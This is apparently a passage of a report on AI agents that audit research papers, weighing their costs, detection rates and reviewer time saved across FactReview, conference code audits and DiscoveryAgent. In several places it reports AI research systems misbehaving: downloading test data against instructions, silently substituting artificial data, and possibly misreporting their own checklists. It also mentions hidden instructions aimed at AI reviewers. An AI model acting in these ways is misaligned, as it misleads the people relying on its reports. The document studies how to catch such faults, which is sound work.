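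## An audit with a fixed budget that checks the main claims first

FabScore tries to settle every number in a paper, so the resources an audit needs depend on how many claims turn out to require running code. An auditor can instead set an audit budget, a limit fixed in advance on time, tokens, computing or money, and spend it on the most important claims first. FactReview, a reviewing system from several universities in the United States and China, works this way. Yue, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested it on 300 papers, allowing 10 million tokens and 60 minutes per paper, including any time spent running code.

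AI systems had generated 52 of these papers. The rest came from ICLR (52 accepted and 52 rejected), a machine learning journal (52), Nature Communications (26) and a set of recent papers (66), so the overall results mostly describe audits of human work. FactReview also accepts papers without code, for which it amounts to a very thorough manuscript review. When the code is public, it adds a static check and reruns the code for a few selected results.

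### From a list of claims to a queue of experiments

The first layer works from the paper alone. Language models look for unclear writing, compare figures and tables with their captions, and match every reference against scholarly databases to find invented or retracted ones. A model then lists the claims, checks that the passage quoted for each one appears in the paper, and marks the core claims. Unlike FabScore, FactReview includes claims without numbers, such as "this is the first method to do X".

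In the second layer, four agents look for evidence. The first searches for related work that the paper doesn't cite, to test claims of novelty. The second redoes the mathematical derivations. The third compares the method described in the paper with the code, and the fourth checks whether an experiment supports each conclusion and whether the comparisons are fair.

The fourth agent also writes an execution plan for every claim that can be checked only by running code. The plan lists candidate commands from the project's code, the values the paper reports, and whether the plan can run and, if not, the reason, such as missing data. The agent also assigns the plan one of three modes: evaluation (such as testing a saved model), analysis (such as recomputing a statistic from stored outputs) or training (fitting the model again).

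The third layer carries out the plans, starting with those for core claims. Among plans of equal priority, those that can run immediately go first. Because training is expensive, the agent trains a model only if the claim is a core claim and the plan fits the budget. Otherwise, the claim gets at most an evaluation or an analysis. Before anything runs, the user sees the plans with their estimated costs and confirms them.

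The core claim of the invented paper from the first section is that accuracy rises from 81.2 to 84.6 percent. FactReview would check this claim first and retrain the classifier if an hour was enough. But the dataset still fails to download, so the script would again switch to artificial data, and the run might well print 84.6. FactReview counts a run as evidence only if its dataset (including the split into training and test data), its metric and the model it evaluates all match the claim. The claim is about the standard dataset, so this run would not count even if the accuracy matched.

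An hour is short for machine learning. The average FARS paper used up to 400 GPU-hours, and an hour on a server with eight GPUs provides 2 percent of that. For a project of that size, FactReview could usually test a saved model but not retrain it. The test would confirm the model's accuracy but wouldn't show that the training described in the paper produced the model.

### Three attempts at repair

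Research code often fails on a new machine, and an agent could use up the entire budget trying to fix it. FactReview limits its agent to three rounds of repair. The agent may change software dependencies, file paths and launch settings, but not the model, data or evaluation, and it records every edit. It may not change an experiment just because the result differs from the paper, since otherwise it could keep adjusting the code until it reproduced the published number.

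Three rounds of repair seem to be enough. An earlier version of the paper, which covered 35 machine learning papers, tracked repairs to the 20 that had code. Before any repair, 11 of the 20 produced a result that matched a claim's conditions. The first round of repair raised this to 12 and the second to 13, while the third added nothing. Allowing repairs increased running time by 45 percent and token use by 58 percent, but it also raised the number of claims confirmed by runs from 65 to 79, out of 96 that needed a run. That gain is worth the extra computation, though it comes from only two more papers producing a matching result and some extra claims in others.

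After the runs, every claim gets one of four labels. A claim is "Supported" if the evidence is sufficient, "Flawed" if no reasonable explanation could rescue it, "Questioned" if the authors might be able to answer the objection, and "Unverified" if there is too little evidence. A language model assesses each piece of evidence, and an ordinary program then applies fixed rules to choose the label. The report lists the flawed claims first and includes no recommendation about acceptance.

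### More problems found, fewer sound claims confirmed

Yue and colleagues compared FactReview with other systems, including two general coding agents with the same instructions and budget. Human annotators had labeled the claims beforehand. In the table, faulty claims are those they labeled flawed or questioned, and sound claims are those they labeled supported.

| System | Faulty claims flagged | Faulty core claims flagged | Faulty claims labeled as supported | Sound claims labeled as supported |
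|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model call (GPT-5.5) | 43.7% | 48.2% | 29.6% | 76.8% |
| Claude Code (Claude Opus 5.0) | 68.9% | 74.6% | 16.8% | 80.4% |
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 70.6% | 73.8% | 15.3% | 81.7% |
| FactReview (GPT-5.5) | 76.4% | 82.1% | 6.8% | 77.6% |

The first column is the detection rate. Yue and colleagues call the third "false support" and the last "coverage". False support is the most dangerous error here, because a reader who trusts the label has no reason to look further. FactReview makes this error less than half as often as Codex with the same underlying model. About two-thirds of the difference comes from finding more faults. The rest comes from leaving more of the faulty claims unverified, 16.8 percent compared with 14.1 percent for Codex.

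That caution also affects sound claims. FactReview fails to confirm 22.4 percent of them, slightly more than either coding agent does. Some of these are false alarms and others are unverified, so its false alarm rate per claim is at most 22.4 percent.

Every system in the comparison had a higher detection rate on core claims, by 3 to 6 points, including the single model call, which ran no experiments. FactReview's higher rate on core claims may therefore not come from its ranking of claims. Faults in core claims may be easier to find, perhaps because papers discuss their main results at greater length.

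The annotators started with claims extracted by FactReview's own software, then removed invalid ones and added missing ones. This could favor FactReview, but the advantage appears to be small, because Codex was marginally better at extracting the claims on the final list. For the 222 papers with suitable public human reviews, Yue and colleagues also counted how many of the reviewers' concerns each system raised. FactReview raised 74.6 percent and Codex 68.3 percent, a gap about as large as the one in the table.

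### $3.20 without an experiment, $14.40 with one

FactReview's model calls cost an average of $3.20 per paper, a little more than the $2.41 it cost to review a manuscript with Skepthical. For papers on which FactReview completed an experiment, the average total was $14.40, including $10.30 for computing. If those runs kept to the one-hour limit, the hardware cost more than $10 an hour, so they probably used more than one GPU.

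The token limit is a poor guide to what an audit will cost. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* page lists $5 per million tokens of new input, 50 cents for input that the model has recently processed, and $30 for output. At these prices, 10 million tokens could cost from $5 to $300, before the surcharge for very long prompts. The average paper cost $3.20, which buys at most 6.4 million tokens even at the lowest rate, so it stayed well below the limit. An organization that wants to control its spending should probably set the limit in dollars.

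A cheaper model would lower the model bill but could raise the total cost. The earlier version of *FactReview* compared several models on the same 12 execution tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on ten, at 68 cents per task, and Claude Haiku 4.5 on five, at 16 cents. Counting only model calls, each success cost 82 cents with Opus and 38 cents with Haiku. If each attempt also used $10.30 of computing, a success would cost about $13 with Opus and $25 with Haiku. The actual gap is probably narrower, since many failed runs stop early.

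### What the experiments added

Yue and colleagues followed 28 papers with code through FactReview's execution layer. It completed an experiment for 14 of them, but only eight of those experiments yielded valid evidence about a claim. At $10.30 per completed experiment, all 14 cost about $144 in computing, or $18 for each paper with usable evidence.

The earlier version got usable evidence from 13 of 20 papers, a much higher success rate. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that the system got worse, because the two samples contain different papers and the newer tests may also have applied stricter rules. Still, an auditor can't count on getting a result from a project just because its code is public. In the earlier sample, the most common obstacle was the software environment, followed by crashes during the run and metrics that the code never wrote out.

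To measure what execution contributes, Yue and colleagues switched it off and labeled the claims again. Coverage fell from 80.0 to 76.8 percent, and false support rose from 6.5 to 8.0 percent. The starting values differ slightly from those in the table, presumably because this test used a different set of papers. With execution on, the audit confirmed 32 more of every 1,000 sound claims and wrongly labeled 15 fewer of every 1,000 faulty claims as supported.

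These are small gains for the money. Suppose 100 papers with code contain 20 claims each, a quarter of the claims are faulty, and an experiment runs to completion for half of the papers. The computing would cost $515. It would confirm 48 more sound claims and keep seven or eight faulty ones from getting a "Supported" label, at nearly $70 per faulty claim stopped. By comparison, checking the literature raised FactReview's detection rate by 14.6 points and needed no GPU.

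The effect of execution was uneven across papers, though. Most papers gained nothing from it because no run produced valid evidence, so the effect on the rest must have been much larger than the three-point average. Execution also had a much larger effect in the earlier version, where runs succeeded more often. Removing it changed 17.0 percent of the claim labels, about three times as many as removing the literature search.

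Running every paper's code is still hard to justify on the newer numbers, but $14.40 is a low price for testing the main result of a paper that other people intend to build on. The developers' defaults fit this view, since execution was off unless users asked for it, according to the README for DEFENSE-SEU's *FactReview* code release in May 2026.

Ranking the claims makes the $10.30 more useful by directing it to the core ones. Nobody has measured how much this helps, because that would require repeating the audit on the same budget with the claims in random order.

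### Reviewing with and without the report

Someone still has to read the audit report and decide what to do about it. Yue and colleagues measured how long this takes in a study of 36 papers, which people reviewed unaided, with Codex, or with a FactReview report. The last column of the table shows the cost of the reviewers' time at $50 an hour, excluding the cost of the AI.

| Condition | Minutes per paper | Issues found per paper | Minutes per issue | Cost of human time |
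|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 95.6 | 5.6 | 17.1 | $80 |
| With Codex | 33.7 | 7.1 | 4.7 | $28 |
| With FactReview | 24.8 | 9.4 | 2.6 | $21 |

Reviewers using FactReview took about a quarter as long and found two-thirds more issues than they did unaided. Including $3.20 for model calls, a review costs about $24, compared with $80 unaided. Even an audit that costs $14.40 pays for itself once it saves the reviewer 18 minutes.

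Most of the time saved doesn't depend on FactReview's particular design, since Codex alone saves 62 of the 71 minutes. FactReview's clearer advantage over Codex is the 2.3 additional issues per paper, but this is also the least certain number in the study. Reviewers' issues counted only if they matched a reference list, which Yue and colleagues had built partly from claims that FactReview extracted. A reviewer working from a FactReview report was therefore more likely to word and divide the problems as the list did, and a real problem that only an unaided reader noticed might not have counted.

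The reviewers were students, which could distort the comparison in either direction. An experienced referee would probably find more than 5.6 issues unaided, leaving less for the report to add, but might dismiss false alarms faster than a student can. Yue and colleagues prepared the reports beforehand, so the 24.8 minutes don't include the audit's running time, which can be up to an hour. That delay matters little to a conference that can run audits overnight, but a reviewer who starts one has to wait for it.

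The earlier version of *FactReview* reports another reviewing study with smaller savings. A small group of researchers took 50.6 minutes per paper unaided and 31.6 minutes with a report, so they saved 19 minutes, compared with 71 in the other study. Adding a one-page visual summary reduced the time to 21.3 minutes. The times with a report are fairly similar in the two studies, but the unaided times differ by a factor of almost two. The time an audit report saves therefore depends mainly on how long people would otherwise have spent on the paper.

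Surveys suggest that real referees spend longer than either group did. *Examining uncertainty in journal peer reviewers' recommendations* reports a median of three hours per review at three journals and cites an international survey with a median of five. *Scientific sinkhole* puts a first review at about four hours and $179 in wages, or roughly $45 an hour. *A billion-dollar donation* collects earlier surveys with averages of up to 8.5 hours. These times are reviewers' own estimates, and the same paper warns that people tend to overestimate how long they work. Real reviews also include tasks that an audit report doesn't shorten much, such as judging whether the research question was worth asking.

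Even the smaller saving would matter for a large conference. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) reports that ICLR 2027 had 40,458 papers with public ratings and 125,048 reviews by early November 2026. It assumes three hours per review, or about 375,000 hours in total. Running FactReview on every paper without completing any experiments would cost around $130,000. If each review then took 19 minutes less, reviewers would save about 40,000 hours, worth $2 million at $50 an hour.

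This calculation assumes that faster reviews are equally good, which the study's count of issues can't show. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) warns that people who receive AI suggestions may defer to them, and we don't yet know whether reviewers catch the AI's errors or pass them on. FactReview labels about one faulty claim in 15 as supported. An unaided reader might have questioned some of those claims, but a reader who has 25 minutes and sees them labeled as supported probably won't. Researchers could measure this by planting wrong labels in some reports and counting how many the reviewers correct.

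## Auditing every paper at a conference

FactReview's developers chose the papers for their test, but a conference has to audit every paper it receives before a deadline, and then decide what to ask of its authors. Agents4Science 2025 and STAI-X 2026 both had AI agents check the code behind their papers, but only the STAI-X audit has published figures for token use and time.

### Code audits at Agents4Science

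Agents4Science, a conference where every paper had an AI as its main author, received 253 complete submissions. Three language models reviewed each one, according to *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025). Human experts also reviewed the 79 with the highest scores, and the organizers accepted 48. Automated checks looked for invented references and for hidden instructions aimed at the AI reviewers. Bianchi and colleagues don't mention code audits, but the conference's *Paper Submissions* page has a column for the result of "an agentic audit on the submitted codebase", with a link to the full report where one exists.

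Neither source gives the number of audits or their cost, but the cost was probably small. For submission 284, Claude Code listed files with about 3,150 lines, or perhaps 35,000 tokens, and it seems to have run none of the code. If each audit cost $0.60, the same as the benchmark audits used above to estimate FabScore's price, auditing all 253 submissions would have cost about $150.

BadScientist (submission 284) presents a system that writes deliberately unsound papers to see whether AI reviewers will accept them. In Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025), Claude Code rated the submission high-risk and marked two flags as critical. One was for calling GPT-5, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, which Claude Code said "do not exist in OpenAI's public API as of January 2025". The report is dated October 14, 2025, and OpenAI had released all four models by then. GPT-5 was also one of the conference's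 three AI reviewers.

Claude Code had presumably relied on its training data, which predated those releases. Because of this mistake, it concluded that nobody could reproduce the work without private infrastructure, and it advised reviewers to demand an explanation of the names. Anyone who follows the field would see the error in seconds, but only if they read the report before acting on the rating.

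Repeating the audit would probably not help, because every run of the same model has the same outdated knowledge. The confusion about dates also affected other audits. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report: Submission 157* is dated October 15, 2024, a year before the conference, and the report on submission 197 is also dated 2024. Giving the agent the current date and letting it look up the provider's list of models would add almost nothing to the cost of an audit.

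The other critical flag on BadScientist was sound. The submission contained no experimental results, only a link to an anonymous external site, and no scripts for calculating the paper's statistics. A high-risk rating might therefore have been reasonable even without the mistake. The conference chose BadScientist as one of its three outstanding papers, according to Agents4Science's *Conference Recording* page.

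Claude Code did much better on submission 295, a paper about using language models to discover catalysts. The paper reports that 82 percent of its candidate materials were thermodynamically stable, meaning that an energy measure fell below 0.05 electronvolts per atom. In Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025) on this paper, Claude Code quoted the function that estimates this measure. The function is a placeholder that returns a random number between 0 and 0.2, so about 25 percent of materials would pass. Another placeholder in the code would pass about 50 percent, so neither could plausibly have produced the 82 percent.

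Even this audit included a weak flag, because Claude Code treated values with 16 decimal places as a sign of placeholder data, and Python prints ordinary calculated numbers that way. The quoted functions are strong evidence without it, and Claude Code rated the risk as critical. The paper still received a spotlight presentation, but the audit took place eight days before the conference, when the organizers may already have settled the program.

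### One agent for every table and figure

*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes an audit of all 36 papers accepted at STAI-X 2026. A paper could not appear in the proceedings until its authors had resolved the problems the audit found.

Authors first filled in a checklist with a row for each experimental figure or table in the main text. In each row, they gave the script and command that produce the result, the expected output and running time, and the differences to expect between runs. They also said whether the submitted materials could reproduce the result fully, partly or not at all.

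A main agent then identified 74 figures and 59 tables and assigned a separate checker agent to each of the 133. The checker had 30 minutes to find the relevant code, compare it with the paper and run what it could. A verifier agent then reviewed the checker's evidence, corrected unsupported findings and judged whether the authors needed to do anything. People compared every regenerated plot with the one in the paper and approved each request before it went to the authors as an issue on GitHub, a platform for sharing code.

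The agents assessed the result and the need for action separately. For each item, they recorded whether the code had produced fresh output, what had limited the check, and whether the output matched the paper. The verifier then considered this record alongside the authors' declarations, the audit budget and the conference's rules. If private data prevented a full run and the authors had said so, the result stayed unverified but the authors received no request. If the authors had promised code that was missing, they received a request.

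| Outcome of the run | Items | Authors needed to act | No action needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh output | 48 | 3 | 45 |
| No fresh output | 85 | 17 | 68 |
| Total | 133 | 20 | 113 |

A conference that sent a request for every failed run would have sent 85, four-fifths of them unjustified in the verifier's judgment. It would also have missed three items whose code ran but gave incomplete or mismatched results. The agents had selected 20 items, and the reviewers published 20 issues in ten papers, so the reviewers apparently turned down none of the requests.

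Fourteen of the 20 issues concerned code missing from the release, and nine of those came from a single paper. All ten teams of authors updated their code in response, but only two revised their manuscripts. The audit clearly improved the released code, but there is much less evidence that it caught wrong results.

It also left a lot unverified. Fully reproducing 68 items (not the same 68 as in the table) would have exceeded the available time or resources. Only 48 items produced any new output, some of it from reduced versions of the experiments.

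A slightly longer time limit would probably have made little difference. The agents spent 6.34 hours running commands during the whole initial audit, an average of less than three minutes per item. They could read the authors' estimates of running time and skip any experiment that would not fit, and a five-hour experiment would still not fit if the limit rose from 30 to 60 minutes.

### What the audit used

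The token logs from the initial audit are missing, so the available figures come from later runs. Dong and colleagues repeated that audit on the ten papers that had received issues, three times with the authors' checklists and three times with blank ones. They also recorded the official reassessment, in which agents checked the authors' replies and revised code.

| | Repeated initial audit | Reassessment |
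|---|---|---|
| Mean tokens per paper | 25.13 million | 13.09 million |
| Median time per paper | 40.1 minutes | 21.9 minutes |
| Range of times | 17.9–57.6 minutes | 18.1–51.2 minutes |

The times for the repeated audit come from the runs with completed checklists, but the token average appears to also include the runs with blank checklists.

The initial audit had found a problem in each of these ten papers, so they are not a random sample. They were about the same size as the others, with 3.9 items per paper compared with 3.6. But an agent may use more tokens when it searches a repository for code that isn't there, or fewer when there is nothing to run, so the direction of the bias is unclear. The repeated audits also used a newer model, GPT-5.6-Sol instead of GPT-5.5.

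If the averages held for the whole conference, 36 audits and ten reassessments would have used just over a billion tokens. The price depends mostly on how many of those tokens were cheap repeated input, since an agent sends its earlier work back to the model at each step. If 90 percent of the tokens were repeated input, 9 percent new input and 1 percent output, an audit would cost about $30 at GPT-5.5's prices and a reassessment about $16. The whole conference would cost roughly $1,240, or $62 per issue. If only half of the tokens were repeated input, an audit would cost about $75.

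That estimate leaves out all the human work, because Dong and colleagues do not report how many hours it took. Reviewers had to compare plots, approve requests, read replies and decide when to close each issue. Authors had to fill in the checklists and repair their code. If each of the 133 checklist rows took ten minutes, authors would have spent 22 hours on the checklists alone. At $50 an hour, that time is worth $1,100, nearly as much as the estimated model bill.

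After the reassessment, the agents recommended closing 15 issues and keeping five open. Human reviewers overruled them on two of the five, closing those issues without asking the authors for anything more. In one of these cases, the agent had reported a calculation as missing because it was not in the script named on the checklist, and a reviewer found it elsewhere in the repository. The other three issues needed further clarification from the authors. One of these was closed less than 15 hours after the reviewer's question, but that elapsed time is a poor measure of how long anyone worked.

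### 55 times the tokens of a manuscript review

Goyal and colleagues report that ScholarPeer, Google's manuscript reviewer, uses about 455,000 tokens per paper. The repeated STAI-X audits used about 55 times as many. This ratio is only a rough guide, partly because automated reviewers differ so much. *ProReviewer* (2026) gives token counts for several of them.

| Manuscript reviewer | Tokens per paper | Tokens in a STAI-X audit, as a multiple |
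|---|---|---|
| A model that reads the paper once | about 20,000 | about 1,260 |
| ProReviewer, which works in about 20 steps | about 135,000 | about 190 |
| ScholarPeer | about 455,000 | about 55 |
| TreeReview, which splits the review into 85–102 questions | about 630,000 | about 40 |

Token counts also predict price poorly. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), two review systems each cost about 50 cents per paper, although one used about twice as many tokens as the other. The mismatch is larger when the systems run on different models. A ProReviewer review costs less than a cent at the prices of a small open model, while a ScholarPeer review uses three to four times as many tokens and costs $1.20. Under the assumptions that gave $30 for a STAI-X audit, the audit costs about 25 times as much as a ScholarPeer review, which is less than half the ratio of their token counts.

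ScholarPeer also spends some of its tokens searching the literature, which the STAI-X agents did not need to do, and it never opens the code. The STAI-X audit ran its model at a very high reasoning setting, which uses more tokens.

The way an audit divides its work probably affects its token use too. FactReview's average audit used at most 6.4 million tokens, judging by its model bill, so a STAI-X audit used at least about four times as many. At STAI-X each figure or table had its own checker, and a verifier then went over the evidence, so several agents may have read the same paper and repository. FabScore avoids some of this repetition by doing the static check for all claims in one session. A conference with a tight budget could try the same, and use a separate agent only for each item that requires running code. Nobody has tested whether this would find fewer problems at STAI-X.

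### How checklists guide and narrow the search

The repeated audits show how much the agents relied on the authors' declarations. Every time, the agents thought fewer of the ten papers' 39 figures and tables needed action when they had the checklists.

| Repeat | Items needing action, completed checklist | Items needing action, blank checklist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 28 |
| 2 | 25 | 29 |
| 3 | 21 | 27 |

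Across the three repeats, this is 58.1 percent of assessments with checklists and 71.8 percent without. Each request that an agent doesn't make saves an author and a reviewer some work. Checklists can also save computing time. In one paper, the authors estimated that the first stage of an experiment would take six to ten hours and gave a separate command for the later analysis. All three agents with this information skipped the long stage, tried the analysis and found that its script was missing. Dong and colleagues do not report token use separately for the two conditions, so it is unclear whether checklists made the audits cheaper.

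But fewer requests are an improvement only if the dropped ones were unjustified, and there was no independent list of real problems to check them against. In one case, agents missed a real problem because they followed the checklist. The authors had specified that a table should be assembled from saved results. All three agents with the checklist did this and cited the instruction as their reason for not rerunning the experiments. One of the three agents with a blank checklist traced the numbers back to the datasets and read the code that had generated them. It reproduced the table but also found that the code used a different threshold from the one in the paper.

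This discrepancy matters more than many of the missing scripts because it concerns whether the paper describes its experiment correctly. A check that only compared numbers would have missed it, since the numbers matched. But the blank checklist wasn't a reliable fix, because only one agent in three found the problem.

The risk grows if an automated research system fills in its own checklist. In the invented paper from the first section, the system would name the plotting script as the source of the figure, and an agent following the checklist might never look for the experiment behind the typed-in baseline. This could happen without any intent to deceive, because the plotting script does produce the figure. Deliberate manipulation is also possible. Dong and colleagues cite an earlier test of an AI checklist assistant at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in which rewritten explanations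 earned better evaluations even though the manuscripts had not changed.

As a precaution, auditors could use the checklist to plan runs but have the agent trace at least the core claims back to the original data. They could also audit a small random sample of papers a second time with a blank checklist. At about $30 each, doing this for four of the 36 papers would add about $120 to the model bill.

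The numbers in the table also vary between repeats of the same audit, from 21 to 25 with a completed checklist. The initial audit raised 20 issues in these papers. Dong and colleagues did not repeat the audit on the 26 papers in which it raised no issues. A second audit might well raise issues in some of those, so the figure of ten papers with problems is probably too low.

### Reproduction checks at MLSys and ICML

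MLSys 2026, a conference on machine learning systems, also had an agent check papers and then the authors' clarifications and repairs. Dong and colleagues report that the agent sometimes read training logs that authors supplied instead of repeating the full training. They give no costs for these checks.

Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a 19-day event in which 1,221 volunteers used their own coding agents to try to reproduce papers accepted at ICML 2026, one of the largest machine learning conferences. They published a logbook of each attempt, producing 6,816 logbooks that covered 2,226 papers and 35,908 claims. An automated judge then gave a verdict on each claim. It found at least one verified claim in 51 percent of the papers and at least one falsified or contested claim in 23 percent. Only 266 papers, or 12 percent, had all their claims reproduced.

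The total cost is unknown, but the organizers published what they contributed. They offered $20 in GPU credit to each of the first 750 participants who asked, according to ICML 2026 Agent Repro's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, and all 750 places were taken. ICML 2026 Agent Repro also lists $4,500 in prizes, paid in computing credit. The organizers therefore contributed at most $19,500, or just under $9 per paper.

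This amount is a subsidy, and the real cost was certainly higher. At least 471 participants received no starting credit, and people used their own coding agents. For some papers the main expense was access to paid language models, which GPU credit does not cover, although participants could substitute a comparable open model. The participants' time was probably worth more than all these expenses. If each logbook took only half an hour of someone's time at $50 an hour, the labor was worth about $170,000, almost nine times the subsidy.

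Participants chose their own papers, so the results do not show what it would cost to check all of ICML. Each claim earned two points for a full reproduction or a full falsification and one point for a small-scale test. Rewarding falsifications and reproductions equally was a good decision because it gave participants no reason to prefer a positive result. But the points did not depend on how much an experiment cost, so the system favored papers with cheap experiments.

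Each paper had about three logbooks on average, which revealed that independent teams had reached conflicting results on 242 papers. Some apparent falsifications were the auditors' own mistakes. In one case, the organizers withdrew a claim that a paper was wrong after discovering that the reproduction had compared running times in different units. Other findings held up, including a flawed theorem about robustness and a mismatch between the loss function in a paper and the one in its code. Authors have confirmed several findings and begun making corrections.

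## Records built for auditing, and what a person finds in an hour

At STAI-X, a reviewer had to search a repository for a calculation that an agent had wrongly reported as missing. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, argue that most of the effort of checking an AI-written report goes into tracing each claim to its evidence, and little into reading the report. If they are right, developers could reduce that effort by arranging a run's records so that the evidence is easy to find. The developers of DiscoveryAgent and XCIENTIST, two research systems described in 2026, have tried this and measured some of the effects.

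### A checkpoint for every query

DiscoveryAgent tests one hypothesis per round (Queen, Ciuca and colleagues, *DiscoveryAgent*, 2026). A lead agent runs each round by sending queries, one at a time, to helper agents that write code or search the web. Between rounds, a scientist can choose or rewrite the next hypothesis, or let the system continue alone.

After each query, the system saves a checkpoint file with the agents' conversations, the intermediate results, the report so far and the settings, along with a human-readable summary. It also saves a log and a report for each round. The code, data and figures are in a separate folder under Git, a tool that keeps earlier versions of files. The system labels every saved version with its round and query, so an auditor can trace a sentence in the report to the query behind it, and then to the code as it was then.

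This history would help with the invented paper from the first section. The final plotting script contains the number 81.2 with no explanation, but an auditor could find the version where the number first appears, open the matching checkpoint, and learn that the baseline run had just hit its time limit.

The audit agent is a coding agent with access to all these files, normally read-only. It can start from a timeline of the run, search for keywords and open a detailed file only when it needs one, so the whole record doesn't have to fit into a prompt. In a second mode it can rerun analyses, and it saves its work in a separate folder to keep new scripts apart from the original ones.

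Audit agents have found faults this way. In a project on the effects of protein mutations, an agent traced some stored predictions to test data that had been downloaded against instructions, and identified the round in which it happened. Queen and colleagues restored the checkpoint from the end of round 5, blocked the download and continued from there, so they didn't have to rerun the earlier rounds. In a genetics project, an audit revealed that DiscoveryAgent had grouped genes into families by the first letters of their names, which undermined that round's conclusion.

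### Fifty claims, half of them false

To measure how well auditors can use these records, Queen and colleagues compared three systems on one task, classifying stars by how their brightness varies. The other two were Kosmos, which runs many investigations in parallel, and a general coding agent repeatedly prompted to keep working. The researchers took 50 claims from each system's final report and falsified 25 of them. They did this five times per system, with different selections each time. In some claims they changed a number or a sample size. In others they exaggerated an effect, removed a caveat or described a validation step that never took place.

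An auditor model then received the 50 claims and the system's records, and labeled each claim supported, misrepresented or uncertain. Only "misrepresented" counted as a detection. The auditors were three OpenAI models of different strength, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, with the same tools and instructions.

Queen and colleagues report the results as F1 scores. F1 combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with the detection rate:

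F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

The score runs from 0 to 1. An auditor that catches 24 of the 25 false claims and wrongly flags one true claim scores 0.96. One that flags all 50 claims scores 0.67, because it catches every false claim but half of its flags are wrong.

Sol, the strongest auditor, scored 0.965 on DiscoveryAgent's records and lower on those from Kosmos and the coding agent. Given only the reports, it scored 0.268 for DiscoveryAgent, 0.135 for Kosmos and 0.315 for the coding agent.

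The report-only scores are lower than an auditor would get by flagging everything, so Sol must have flagged very few claims. If at least half of its flags on the DiscoveryAgent report were right, it caught only four or five of the 25 false claims. The low scores partly reflect justified caution, because "uncertain" is scored as a miss even though it is a sensible label for a claim whose evidence the auditor cannot see.

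One of the missed claims shows why having the records may not be enough. The coding agent had used the same validation data to choose its best model and to measure that model's final performance, which tends to make the result look too good. The agent warned about this in its report, and the researchers removed the warning. An auditor could still have found the problem, but only by noticing that two separate experiments used the same data, because no single file connected them. All three audits of this claim missed the change, which left no wrong number to search for.

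Even wrong numbers were hard to catch when the correct ones took extra steps to find. The Kosmos report overstated the share of stars with data from one color filter, giving 58.7 percent instead of 44.3. The dataset summary, the obvious file to check, only referred to another file that contained the correct value, and three of six audits missed the error.

The three systems made different claims, so DiscoveryAgent's false claims could have been easier to spot. Queen and colleagues had other language models rate the difficulty of each falsified claim without knowing which system it came from. DiscoveryAgent's advantage remained among claims of similar difficulty.

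A more serious limitation is that the researchers falsified the claims after the run had finished and left the records intact. DiscoveryAgent's stored reports probably contain many of the original claims, so an auditor could catch a change by comparing two texts. That is much easier than finding a result that was wrong from the start and appears consistently in every file. The 0.965 is good evidence that an auditor can trace claims through these records, but it doesn't measure how many of an AI system's own errors the auditor would catch.

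The star project was also fairly small, with 38 queries compared with 160 in DiscoveryAgent's economics project. Half of the claims were false, a larger share than in most of the papers discussed so far. Suppose Sol misses one false claim in 25 and wrongly flags one true claim in 25. In a report with 50 claims, five of them false, it would catch nearly all five and wrongly flag about two others, so roughly three in four flags would be right.

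### When a cheaper auditor is good enough

Terra and Luna scored only slightly below Sol on DiscoveryAgent's records, but fell further behind on the records from Kosmos and the coding agent. This suggests that good records can partly make up for a weaker auditor. At the prices listed in OpenAI's *Flagship models*, using a weaker auditor could save a large share of the cost. The last column of the table estimates the cost of an audit of about 25 million tokens, the average at STAI-X, again assuming that 90 percent of the input is repeated.

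| Auditor | Dollars per million new input tokens | Dollars per million output tokens | Estimated cost of a 25-million-token audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.00 | 20.00 | $23 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.00 | 12.00 | $12 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.20 | 1.20 | $1.20 |

An audit that only reads files would probably use fewer tokens, which would lower all three estimates. A weaker model might need more steps to find the same evidence.

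Luna saves about $22 per audit in this example, but one extra false flag that takes an expert 30 minutes to clear costs $25. So when people check every flag, Luna is worth using only if it adds less than one false flag per paper. It makes more sense for triage, where nobody has to check each flag, or for audits that would otherwise be too expensive to run.

### Eight people with one hour each

Queen and colleagues also tested whether an audit agent helps people find errors. They had DiscoveryAgent's audit agents write a paper about an unfinished version of the protein project, and used language models to propose 75 false statements to insert. They then removed the easy ones, the duplicates and those nobody could reasonably find in an hour, which left 36.

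Eight machine learning researchers each had an hour, which they timed themselves, to review the paper. All eight received the paper and the code, and four also received the checkpoints and an audit agent they could question. GPT-5.6 Sol matched their findings to the list of inserted errors, and the researchers settled the two unclear cases by hand.

| | Paper and code | With checkpoints and audit agent |
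|---|---|---|
| Findings per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Inserted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Findings that matched an inserted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

At $50 an hour, the reviewers' time cost about $14 per inserted error found when they used the audit agent, and $200 when they did not. Findings that matched none of the inserted errors were not necessarily wrong, since a paper written by AI may contain other flaws.

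According to the abstract, scientists with audit agents found 14 times as many valid errors, but this ratio depends on a single match in the other group. Two more matches there would have reduced it to less than five. The evidence for some benefit is stronger, but even if all four people with the agent had done better than the other four, a split that complete, in either direction, would occur by chance in one of 35 random assignments. A trial with eight people and one paper can show that the idea is promising, but it is too small to estimate how much time a conference would save.

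The study also can't separate the effect of the records from the effect of AI help. Queen and colleagues let the group with only the paper and code use keyword search but no AI tools. In the review study by Yue and colleagues, an ordinary coding agent accounted for most of the time saved. A third group with the paper, the code and an ordinary coding agent would have shown what the checkpoints add. Some of the inserted errors may also have contradicted only the logs, which the first group didn't receive.

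Even with the audit agent, people found only about a tenth of the inserted errors. In the star project, an agent working alone had caught nearly all of the false claims. The two tests used different papers and the human study left out the easy errors, so the rates aren't directly comparable. But the agent working alone had to judge every claim on a list, while the reviewers had to decide what to ask about and then write up each finding. Experts might make better use of an hour by checking the problems flagged by an agent that has already gone through the whole paper.

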